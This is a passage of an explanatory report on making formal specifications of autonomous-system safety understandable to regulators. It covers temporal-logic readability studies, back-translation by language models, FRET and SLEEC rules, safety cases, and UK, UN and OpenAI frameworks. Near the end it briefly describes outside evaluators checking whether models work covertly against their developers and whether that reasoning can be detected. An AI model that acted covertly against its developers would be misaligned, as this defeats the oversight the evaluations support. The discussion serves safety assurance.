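Prasad and colleagues tried PICK on people with almost no knowledge of LTL. In three tasks that began with three to nine candidate formulas, people had to judge a median of 8 to 13 traces. That is manageable for one rule, but the medians don't measure how often people ended up with the formula they wanted.

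The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* described the checking of formulas by non-experts as a central challenge. Language models can now write grammatically correct formulas, but people without training in logic still have trouble telling whether a formula matches the original requirement.

### How far the results apply to regulators

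Siu and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict how well people would check real robots. Most of their participants were lay people, and in the second experiment only seven rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5, whereas a regulator that relied on formulas would presumably hire people who could read them. The closest available comparison is Greenman and colleagues' 29 researchers, who misread about one formula in seven.

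The task was also harder than understanding a text, because people judging a set of rules in the game had to foresee everything the rules allowed. A regulator approving a rule faces much the same task, but a test engineer who wants to know why a car failed the speed rule only needs to understand one formula and one trace. The MIT results are therefore stronger evidence against using formulas to decide what the rules should be than against using them to report test results.

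A computer could have solved the game because winning was exactly defined. Hurley and colleagues used that definition as a stand-in for goals that are harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A program can't check rules against a goal like that until someone has formalised the goal. Regulators would therefore have to do the same kind of checking as the participants, with a less clearly defined goal and usually longer rules. But they would know their field, whereas the participants were new to both games, which the researchers had invented.

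Practice may matter as well. Participants in both experiments learned the notation and took the test in a single session, whereas a designer and a regulator might work with the same few dozen formulas for years. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that people soon get faster with familiar material. In one of their exercises, the median student spent 34 seconds on the first version of a specification and 14.5 seconds on the third. These times don't measure accuracy, but Vinter and colleagues' finding about years of experience suggests that accuracy also improves, though more slowly.

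Participants also worked alone, for a small payment, and most had no software to test their reading. A regulator's staff could run a formula on invented traces, ask a colleague and come back to it the next day. They would have more to lose from a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, but Hurley and colleagues suggest they might do better than experts in logic, because their work trains them to look for cases that meet the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose.

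### Whether two readers would agree

All of these experiments compared each participant's answer with the correct answer. No published study appears to have tested whether a designer and a regulator understand the same formula in the same way, which is what matters most for a shared specification.

The existing scores allow only a rough estimate of how often two readers would agree. If two people each misread 15 per cent of formulas, as the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study did, and their mistakes were independent, both would read a formula correctly about 72 per cent of the time. On the harder task of judging whether a set of rules is valid, two people who were each right 65 per cent of the time would give the same answer in about 55 per cent of cases, little better than chance.

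People's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because many readers share the same misconceptions. If a designer and a regulator both take U to mean weak until, their verdicts will match each other but not those of the program that checks the traces. An affirmation bias would have a similar effect, since two people inclined to accept a rule will often accept the same bad one. A test of a shared specification would therefore have to measure more than agreement. The designer and the regulator could separately judge the same 20 traces against a formula, and a researcher could compare their verdicts with each other and with the program's. This would show where the two people understand the formula differently and where they share a misunderstanding.

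## The view that people should agree on plain-language restatements

If people misread formulas, a regulator and a designer could agree on plain-language descriptions of them instead. A program would translate each requirement into a formula and then describe the formula in ordinary English, a step researchers call back-translation. The two sides would read and approve only the description.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, describe in detail how this could work. They use large language models, which can now translate most requirements into STL, but argue that a better translator would not be enough. People leave out thresholds and triggers, or write something slightly different from what they want, and no translator can recover information that the author never wrote down. Ye and Yin compare their method to a capable engineer who repeats an assignment back to a supervisor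 and starts work only once the two agree.

### Translate, restate, correct

The user types a requirement in English, and a language model turns it into an STL formula. A second component then describes the formula in English. It receives only the formula, not the original requirement, so it can't hide a mistake in the formula by describing what the user probably meant. The user compares the description with what they want and either accepts it or writes a correction in English. The model then produces a new formula from the correction and the earlier exchange. The process ends when the user accepts a description or after ten rounds.

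One of Ye and Yin's examples is a requirement that a projector blackout blind remain closed for the next five minutes. The model's first formula was

F≤300 (blind closed)

According to the description, the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The correction was that the blind must stay closed for the whole 300 seconds. The model replaced the operator F with G, the new description matched the requirement, and the loop ended after two rounds. Someone who had never heard of either operator could have made this correction.

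### How well the loop worked

Ye and Yin tested the loop on 500 requirements that experts had written for self-driving cars, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes. In 43 of them, the experts had left out something a formula needs, such as a time limit. Ye and Yin used seven Qwen language models of different sizes for the translation.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
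|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

Ye and Yin summarise the improvement for strong models as a rise from about 89 per cent to between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent, although only the two best models started as high as 89 per cent. The smallest model hardly improved because it often repeated the same formula after each correction.

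The content of the corrections accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate test, Ye and Yin told the models only that their formula was wrong and to try again. Qwen3.8-Max then got 89.9 per cent of the formulas right, compared with 99.5 per cent when it received specific corrections.

No people took part in the main test. A panel of three language models decided whether each description matched the requirement, and a program wrote the corrections. For the 43 incomplete requirements, the simulated user worked from the experts' completed versions, so it always had the missing details, whereas a regulator who has written "promptly" may not yet know how many seconds that should be.

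The panel agreed with experts on 398 of 400 cases that the experts had already labelled. Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the automated loop had accepted and confirmed 629. Language models that compared the requirement directly with the formula, with no description in between, agreed with experts in 93 to 94 per cent of cases. They judged a different set of cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that restating a formula makes mistakes easier to spot.

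Ye and Yin then replaced the simulated user with real people, who supplied 40 requirements and worked through each with all seven models. People accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. Ye and Yin don't report how many people took part, or whether experts checked the accepted formulas. Users accepted only three of the smallest model's 40 results and sent 297 corrections, which suggests that they were paying attention. But the smallest model's mistakes were probably easier to see than a strong model's, so this doesn't show that users would have noticed subtle ones.

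### Matching a sentence and foreseeing its consequences

Ye and Yin's users had a much easier task than participants in the MIT experiments, who did no better with English-like text than with raw formulas. The MIT participants had to work out everything that a set of rules allowed. Ye and Yin's users only had to decide whether one sentence matched something they already had in mind, which doesn't require imagining any behaviour that the sentence leaves open. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict.

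For the same reason, the loop can't detect a bad requirement that the program has translated correctly. If a regulator had asked for the racing rule that lets a car spend almost the whole race on the grass, they would accept an accurate restatement of it.

Reviewers who tend to accept what they see would also weaken the loop. Ye and Yin simulated this by making the judge wrongly accept bad formulas at a rate of 10 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of requirements that ended in acceptance rose to 92 per cent, but the share of correct formulas fell from 76 to 62.5 per cent. A regulator and a designer with careless reviewers would therefore appear to agree more often but end up with worse rules.

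Even an attentive judge can miss an error if the description leaves something out. One requirement was that a car's hazard lights start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an automatic emergency call. After seven rounds, the judge accepted

(switch pressed → F≤0.5 flashing) and (call placed → F≤0.5 flashing)

As printed, this formula has no "always" in front, so it applies only at the first moment of the trace. If the driver presses the switch ten minutes into a journey, the lights don't have to come on. Greenman and colleagues found that leaving out "always" was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas by hand.

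### FRET and its restricted English

A language model may translate the same sentence in different ways on different days. Some researchers avoid this with restricted languages, which allow only sentences that a program can translate by fixed rules. The best known is FRETISH, the language of NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its current form. A sentence can have up to seven parts, including the condition that triggers the requirement, the component it applies to, the timing and the required response. For example:

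Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

FRET matches the sentence to one of 560 templates and fills in the corresponding formula. It also displays an explanation of the requirement. Mavridou and colleagues checked the formulas behind their new templates on randomly generated models, using a separate program to compute the expected verdicts.

The example comes from *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which describes writing FRETISH requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. The team began with 146 English requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong. Two researchers wrote the FRETISH requirements, and two experts, one on the robot and one on FRET, checked every sentence. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the robot expert about unclear wording.

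Some of that time went into choosing numbers. Corrective action in a "timely" manner became action within 30 seconds, and detecting possible collisions with a "high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The robot expert chose these values from laboratory experience. If the number appears in a readable sentence, a regulator who thinks a robot should not miss one collision in ten can object without learning formal logic.

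Writing the requirements in FRETISH also showed which of them overlapped. Chakraborty and colleagues split some requirements into parts and merged others that were the same, which left 117. A program then looked for contradictions and found that one rule made the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while two others made it gather information in more than one way first. The program failed to finish on some groups of requirements, and it can't yet handle probabilities.

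A readable sentence can still mislead. In FRETISH, "upon" refers only to the moment when a condition becomes true, so the formula that FRET generates from the sentence about loss of tracking requires the robot to be still at that step but not at the next. Most people would take the sentence to mean that the robot must stop and stay still until it can track the user again. Unless another rule prevented it, a robot could pause for a single step and then keep moving its arm around a person whose position it had lost. "Whenever" would fix this, because it applies at every step while the condition holds. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that "immediately" also has a technical meaning. It means at the same step in the logic, which does not guarantee that a physical robot stops without delay.

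People who have used FRET mostly speak well of it. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes a team's work with an industrial partner on an aircraft engine controller. It reports that the partner found the FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the English ones, found the tool very easy to use, and valued being forced to think about what each requirement meant. A related paper, *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), reports that logic specialists and engineers could work together in FRETISH without a steep learning curve for either. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from several projects.

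These reports come from people who chose to use the tool, and none of them measured how often readers understood a sentence correctly. At a 2025 seminar, Shahar Maoz of Tel Aviv University complained that researchers have long recommended ready-made patterns as an easier alternative to temporal logic but have done very little research on how easily people learn and use them. Chechik, Kang and colleagues published the seminar's proceedings in *Specification Engineering*.

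### SLEEC rules for lawyers and ethicists

SLEEC, another restricted language, is meant for people who know the law or ethics of a situation but not the engineering. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and its rules have the form "when … then … unless …". A rule for a care robot might require it to open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed.

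Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, asked eight people to write such rules. Two were engineers, and the others worked in law, ethics, philosophy, psychology, medicine and safety analysis. They wrote 233 rules, and a program found 40 problems in them, such as conflicts between rules or harmful behaviour that the rules failed to prevent. Kolyakov and colleagues describe a conflict between two rules for a robot. One has it call the emergency services when a smoke alarm sounds, while the other stops it from calling for a person who has fallen and doesn't consent. The robot can't obey both if the alarm sounds while that person is on the floor.

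The eight participants could write rules in SLEEC, but they found it slow and frustrating. The software did not point out typing errors or undefined terms, so they had to guess what was wrong. When it found a conflict, it listed the value of every measurement at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues then built a version that showed only the relevant values and completed words as people typed. All four people who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one, although they worked on different cases with each.

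The raw output of checking programs seems to be a common obstacle. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes SLEEC as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators, but finds that they have trouble interpreting the example behaviours that these programs produce. It uses a language model to explain the examples. Engineers have the same difficulty. Wilson (2023), in *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results*, summarises a study at Bosch in which automotive engineers were more comfortable with an explained example than with the raw output. Plain language may therefore help regulators and designers at least as much with a program's output as with the rules themselves.

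Readers also need to know SLEEC's conventions. When a rule has several "unless" clauses, the last one that applies takes priority, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). Suppose a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless there is a medical emergency, in which case it opens them. If the user is undressed during an emergency, the robot opens the curtains. If the two exceptions were in the opposite order, it would refuse. A lawyer and an engineer could both find the rule easy to read and still disagree about this case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) attributes many of the problems in SLEEC rules to the widely different expertise of the people who write them, including regulators.

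### Pictures instead of sentences

People can also avoid formulas by drawing what they want. *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) presents a tool in which users choose the shape of a signal, such as a speed that rises above a line and stays there, and fill in the times in an English sentence. The tool then writes the formula in metric temporal logic. After a 90-second tutorial, 20 students with little or no experience of requirements turned ten English descriptions of a car's behaviour into formulas. Experts graded the results from 1 to 5. The students averaged 4.43, and ten people from industry who had worked with requirements averaged 4.76.

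These are high scores, but Hoxha and colleagues did not test how well the same people would have done without the tool. Both groups also had a description to copy from, whereas a regulator has to decide what it wants. The time people spent on a step was unrelated to whether they got it right, which Hoxha and colleagues took as a sign that people did not notice their mistakes. The hardest task required a car's speed to exceed 80 and its engine speed then to stay above 4,000. Another required the high engine speed only if the car exceeded 80. A car that never exceeds 80 passes the second rule but fails the first, and Hoxha and colleagues concluded that their tutorial should explain this difference better.

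### Who controls the translator

Ye and Yin's loop has a single user. If a regulator and a designer each ran their own loop, there would be two translators and two programs for describing formulas. Errors can occur in either the translation or the description. In one case, a home battery had to start charging when solar generation was greater than household demand. The first formula was correct, but the description program turned "greater than" into "not equal to" in all ten rounds, so the simulated user never accepted it. A regulator using this program would reject a formula that the designer's program described correctly, and neither side would know why.

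The opposite error would be worse, because people would approve an incorrect formula. Among the 400 labelled cases, the panel accepted one incorrect formula because the description left it unclear how to group an "and" and an "or". The instruction "reach B or reach C while avoiding A" is ambiguous in the same way. A formula specifies which reading applies, but a careless description of it can reintroduce the ambiguity.

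If the designer supplied all the software, the regulator would know the rule only through the designer's description of it. A public program that used fixed rules to restate formulas in plain language would be safer, because both sides would see the same sentence for the same formula and outsiders could test the program for errors.

The translator also needs supervision, since it may fill in details that nobody has chosen. At the 2025 seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed reported on a comparison of people and language-model agents designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but settled on details too early and lost track of the context. He called the results "specifictions" and concluded that such agents cannot do formalisation reliably without human oversight.

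Another option is to let the designer control the translator and have the regulator check its output. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes a system that could support this. A language model turns a driving task into an LTL formula, describes that formula in English and translates the description into a second formula. A program then checks whether the second formula allows only behaviour that a fixed set of safety rules also allows. If not, the program finds a behaviour that breaks the rules, and the model revises the formula. Li and colleagues report that none of the final formulas violated the rules. A regulator that wrote the rules would not need to trust the translator to follow them.

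The regulator would still depend on the vocabulary, however. Before the check, a language model replaces the terms in the task with the most similar terms from the safety rules. The replacement in Li and colleagues' example is harmless, since "go_straight_500m" becomes "straight_500m". But if a model treated "slow down" and "stop" as equivalent, the program would check a different task. The guarantee also covers only what is in the rules. In the same example, the car has to turn right later and another car is overtaking in the right-hand lane, but the only safety rule shown covers turns, distances and arrival, not other vehicles.

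The same kind of check could also compare two translations of one requirement. If a regulator and a designer each wrote an LTL formula for it, a program could test whether the two formulas accept the same traces. If they don't, the program could produce a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and the two sides could decide whether it should be accepted. This would be harder for STL because, as Ye and Yin note, it is difficult to establish whether two STL formulas mean the same thing.

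### Which text binds

Ye and Yin do not discuss what should happen if people approve a description and later find that the formula means something else. Suppose a regulator and a carmaker approve the description of the hazard-light rule. On the road, the lights fail to come on when a driver presses the switch, but the checking program passes the car because the formula covers only the first moment of the trace.

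If the formula is binding, the carmaker has complied, and the regulator has to accept a rule it never read and would not have wanted. If the description is binding, the car has failed, even though the carmaker designed and tested it against the formula both sides were using. The two sides would also have to argue about the meaning of English sentences again, losing the main advantage of a formula.

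The parties could agree in advance that the formula decides test results until someone finds a trace on which it conflicts with the approved description. They would then correct the formula, issue a new version and repeat the tests, and the regulator would not penalise the designer for relying on the old version. The regulator would still need the power to take an unsafe car off the road in the meantime.

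A conflict between the texts may be hard to notice. One of Ye and Yin's requirements was that a drone reach a band of altitudes within 40 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. The accepted formula requires the drone to be outside the band until it is inside, which sounds right in English. But under the definition of "until" that Ye and Yin print, the first condition must still hold at the moment the second becomes true. The drone would have to be inside and outside the band at once, so every flight would fail. Under another common definition, the first condition can end just before that moment, and the formula works as intended.

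FRET defines the meaning of a FRETISH sentence as the meaning of its formula, so the two texts do not conflict. A regulator could still have approved the dressing robot's rule while reading "upon" in its everyday sense, and the designer could correctly reply that the robot complied. Attaching a few example traces to each approved sentence would make such disputes less likely. A regulator that saw a trace marked as acceptable in which the robot stops for one step and then moves again would probably ask for a different rule.

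## The view that regulators should judge arguments and outcomes, not formulas

On another view, the designer should have to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, and the regulator should challenge that argument and then monitor how the system performs. Neither a formula nor its description would decide whether the system is safe enough, so the choice between them would not matter. Britain and the United Nations have taken this approach to self-driving vehicles, and OpenAI has proposed part of it for training new AI models.

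### Standards for situations nobody foresaw

However many exceptions drafters add to a formal rule, they cover only situations someone thought of in advance. For example, under the formula □(red light → stop), a car breaks the rule if it obeys a police officer who waves it through a red light, even if staying put would block the junction. The drafters can add an exception for police officers, but they will then need another for a car that has to edge over the line to let an ambulance past, and another for a light stuck on red.

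Lawmakers deal with this by setting open standards. "Careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, and a court can apply those words to events that legislators did not foresee. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition that is still not a formula. According to the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), RDW would define a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition resembles the requirements about a pilot's skill that Sogokon and colleagues could not see how to express in logic.

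A standard can also change without redrafting. Sogokon and colleagues note that any reading of "reasonable care" has to follow social norms, which may shift. A court can account for a shift in its next case, whereas a formula keeps the old norm until someone revises it. An exact rule also shows designers the minimum they have to do, which may encourage them to comply with only the letter of the rule.

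The disadvantage is uncertainty. Members of the public at UK government workshops often found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and a carmaker has to decide what it means long before a court does.

### Responsibility for a rule that falls short

Suppose a regulator publishes a formula for safe following distance that assumes strong braking, and a carmaker finds in its own tests that its cars brake badly on wet leaves. The carmaker can still comply with the formula and sell the cars. If one of them then hits another vehicle on wet leaves, the carmaker can say it did what the regulator asked, and the regulator has to defend a braking figure it chose without knowing about the leaves. If the carmaker instead had to show that its cars were safe, it would have to deal with the leaves itself, for example by making the cars drive more slowly in autumn.

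Responsibility-sensitive safety, the account of careful driving behind Hasuo's proposed traffic laws, has drawn a similar objection. According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics say that it focuses on keeping a car from being blamed for an accident, when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. This criticism is not entirely fair, since one of the account's five rules requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

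A legislature can set an exact rule without relieving the designer of responsibility, by making the formula a minimum and keeping a general duty of safety. A carmaker that met the formula but fitted bad brakes would then still break the law. Judging arguments and outcomes doesn't leave all the responsibility with the designer either, because a regulator that has approved a designer's argument will find it hard to disown it after an accident.

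### How a safety case works

The designer usually presents its argument as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be "defensible", which implies that someone will challenge it.

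The designer of the town's driverless shuttle begins with the claim that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers around the loop in daylight. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the designer divides it into smaller ones: that the shuttle avoids pedestrians, that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and that the operator's staff find out about near misses and act on them.

Each of these claims needs evidence. The designer supports the claim about pedestrians with 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision, which by the usual rule of thumb puts the collision rate below about one in a thousand. It supports the claim about the sensors with results from a test track, and the claim about the staff with an audit of their training and incident reports.

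The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Three thousand simulations without a failure are weak evidence if the simulated pedestrians don't behave like real ones, so the designer compares their behavior with video from the town's crossings.

A reviewer then looks for weak points. If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, a collision rate of one in a thousand would allow a collision every five days, so the simulations alone are not nearly enough. The reviewer may also notice that every simulated pedestrian was an adult, although the loop passes a school. The designer can run more tests, lower the shuttle's speed near the school, or narrow the claim to exclude the times when pupils arrive and leave, and not run the shuttle then. The regulator can accept the revised case, reject it or attach conditions.

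The regulator can still question the case after approval. If the shuttle brushes against a cyclist, the regulator can ask which claim was false or missing, and the designer has to correct the case.

### Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Before a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, the transport secretary must decide whether it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. When deciding, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

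The government's draft statement, published in June 2026, contains ten principles, none of which includes a number. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law and the Highway Code, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably and interact safely with emergency services. The principle on hazards calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action", whereas the requirements for the dressing robot had to replace "timely" with 30 seconds.

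The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that Britain's trials would be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. By the rule of thumb above, a fleet would need about three million miles without a serious collision to show that its rate was no higher than one per million miles. Human drivers' collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Above all, the transport secretary has to decide before the vehicles go into service, when there are no collision figures.

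Outcomes can be persuasive once a large fleet exists. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless cars in the United States, on 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The government cautions that other companies' vehicles, or future fleets in Britain, may not do as well.

Some people wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". The government rejected this partly because nobody had defined a higher standard, and partly because it would go beyond the international rules and could delay the vehicles. It argues that careful and competent drivers are safer than average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people. When an earlier government proposed the "careful and competent" standard, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against, and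 many asked what it meant.

Under the draft, the company that has to keep the vehicle up to the self-driving test is also responsible for meeting the principles. The transport secretary must report every year on the whole fleet's performance. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 with the principles still in draft, and the government has said it will consult separately on how authorisation will work. Manufacturers therefore know the standard they are likely to face but not exactly what evidence will satisfy it. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped to adapt driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes, and this may provide part of the answer.

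### The United Nations regulations

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that countries can write into their own law.

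A manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The general standard is again a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The UK consultation paper lists what the manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, which includes monitoring the vehicles in service and reporting on their performance;
- an evaluation of its test methods, whether in simulation, on a track or on real roads;
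- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.

*ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives a similar list for the Global Technical Regulation. According to a session report on the same site, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft regulation does not set a single bright-line measure of performance.

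The UK government expected the UN Regulation to come into force in early 2027. British authorities will check vehicles against it during type approval, which is separate from the decision on the self-driving test.

Even so, the authorities need to agree on what the rules mean. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists preventing fragmented national approaches among the rules' benefits. But if one country's inspectors accept a manufacturer's simulator and another's reject it, the manufacturer faces two requirements under the same text. A UN working party has therefore been drafting guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the working party planned to refine for its September 2026 meeting. The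 need for such guidance supports the case for formal specifications, at least for the parts of the rules that experts can state exactly.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished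 model inside or outside the company.

Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This puts responsibility on the people who know most about the run. But all the reviewers work for the developer, so the proposal does not yet give an outside regulator a way to judge the argument.

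The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubted that carrying out every item would be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A safety case includes an argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable, which a list of precautions does not provide by itself.

By 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public. It had also signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine some of its claims. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have a team of six work inside OpenAI for four months. As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team would test four claims:

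- training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's work resembles a reviewer's challenge to a safety case. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. An outside regulator would also need the power to act on what it found. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The proposal left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments would play.

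### Formal claims inside a safety case

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that a regulator doesn't have to choose between a formula and an argument. The designer of the shuttle could state its claim about pedestrians as

G (distance to nearest pedestrian > 1)

with distances in metres. A program could check the 3,000 simulated encounters against this formula and report the satisfaction rate and the smallest margin. The result would then be evidence in the safety case, and the reviewer could still ask about children. If the shuttle kept to the formula and hit someone anyway, the designer could not defend itself by pointing to the formula, because it had claimed that the shuttle was safe.

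Some of OpenAI's guidelines would also fit this form. One of them says that if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically. With a limit of ten minutes, this becomes

G (alert → F≤10 (acknowledged or paused))

A program could check the logs of every run for violations, but it would not detect a dangerous action that failed to raise an alert, or an engineer who acknowledged every alert and let the run continue. The safety case would need other evidence on both points.

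In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes building much of a safety case from machine-readable statements called formal safety assertions. Each has six parts: a property's name, a plain-language description, how it is measured, the measured value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the result holds. In one example, an image classifier is 85 per cent accurate under a standard attack that alters images to cause mistakes. The evidence includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, so that nobody can attach the result to a different model. A satisfaction rate would fit the same format, with an STL formula as part of the measurement and the traces as evidence.

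Zhao then sets out rules for how these statements change as engineers build the system. When engineers train a model on a dataset, they replace a true-or-false statement that the data contain no personal information with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data. When they combine two models, a rule calculates a new value from the two old ones. A broad property can also depend on narrower ones. In Zhao's example, a system that looks up documents before answering counts as "truthful" only if its data are certified as accurate and its search finds the right material more than 90 per cent of the time.

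A program then updates the safety case whenever the system changes. The program can also block a release that fails a required check, and Zhao reports that a prototype did this for a document-search system. A regulator could use the same records to see which claims a change affected, instead of rereading the whole case.

### What the reviewer still has to judge

A program can apply Zhao's rules, but people have to decide whether the rules are right. To combine two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests a "conservative" rule that takes the lower of their two scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 get a combined score of 0.6. But if the scores are accuracies and the models tend to fail on different inputs, both could be right on as few as 40 per cent of inputs. If the system answers only when the two agree, its true score could be 0.4, and a release that needed 0.5 would pass when it should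 fail.

The definition of "truthful" has a similar weakness. A system can search accurate documents, find the right one and still misstate its contents. Zhao's printed rule reasonably requires a truthful system to pass the two checks, but the release program appears to treat passing them as proof that the system is truthful. A reviewer would have to notice the missing claim about the final answer.

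Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiments tended to accept rules that allowed the blue team to lose. A well-written safety case could similarly lead reviewers to miss flaws, since the designer chooses the claims and presents the evidence in their favour. The experiments did not test safety cases, so this is only a reason to be careful. A regulator could guard against the problem by asking one reviewer to argue that the system is unsafe.

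The reviewer also has to decide how much to trust the measurements. If the distances in the pedestrian formula come from the shuttle's own sensors, a child the sensors miss doesn't count as a pedestrian, so the program will report no violation. However well a program checks the claims in a safety case, it also can't detect a claim the designer left out. In the shuttle example, every formula could hold on every trace without anyone learning that the loop passes a school, but a reviewer who knows the town would ask about it.

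## Whether a formal rule settles what counts as safe

The designer of the driverless shuttle claimed that it would stay more than one metre from pedestrians. A regulator could understand that formula and still think one metre is too close. One answer is to use the physics of braking to calculate the distance, as responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) does for cars. RSS is therefore a good test of whether a formal rule can settle such an argument.

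Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offer RSS as one reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They start from five rules in ordinary language: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. They then turn these rules into equations meant to match how people understand the law, let a car keep up with traffic, and be simple enough to verify.

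### The safe following distance

The first rule is about a car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. It avoids a collision if it covers less ground than the gap plus the front car's braking distance. The safe distance is therefore the distance the rear car travels while responding, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance:

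d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

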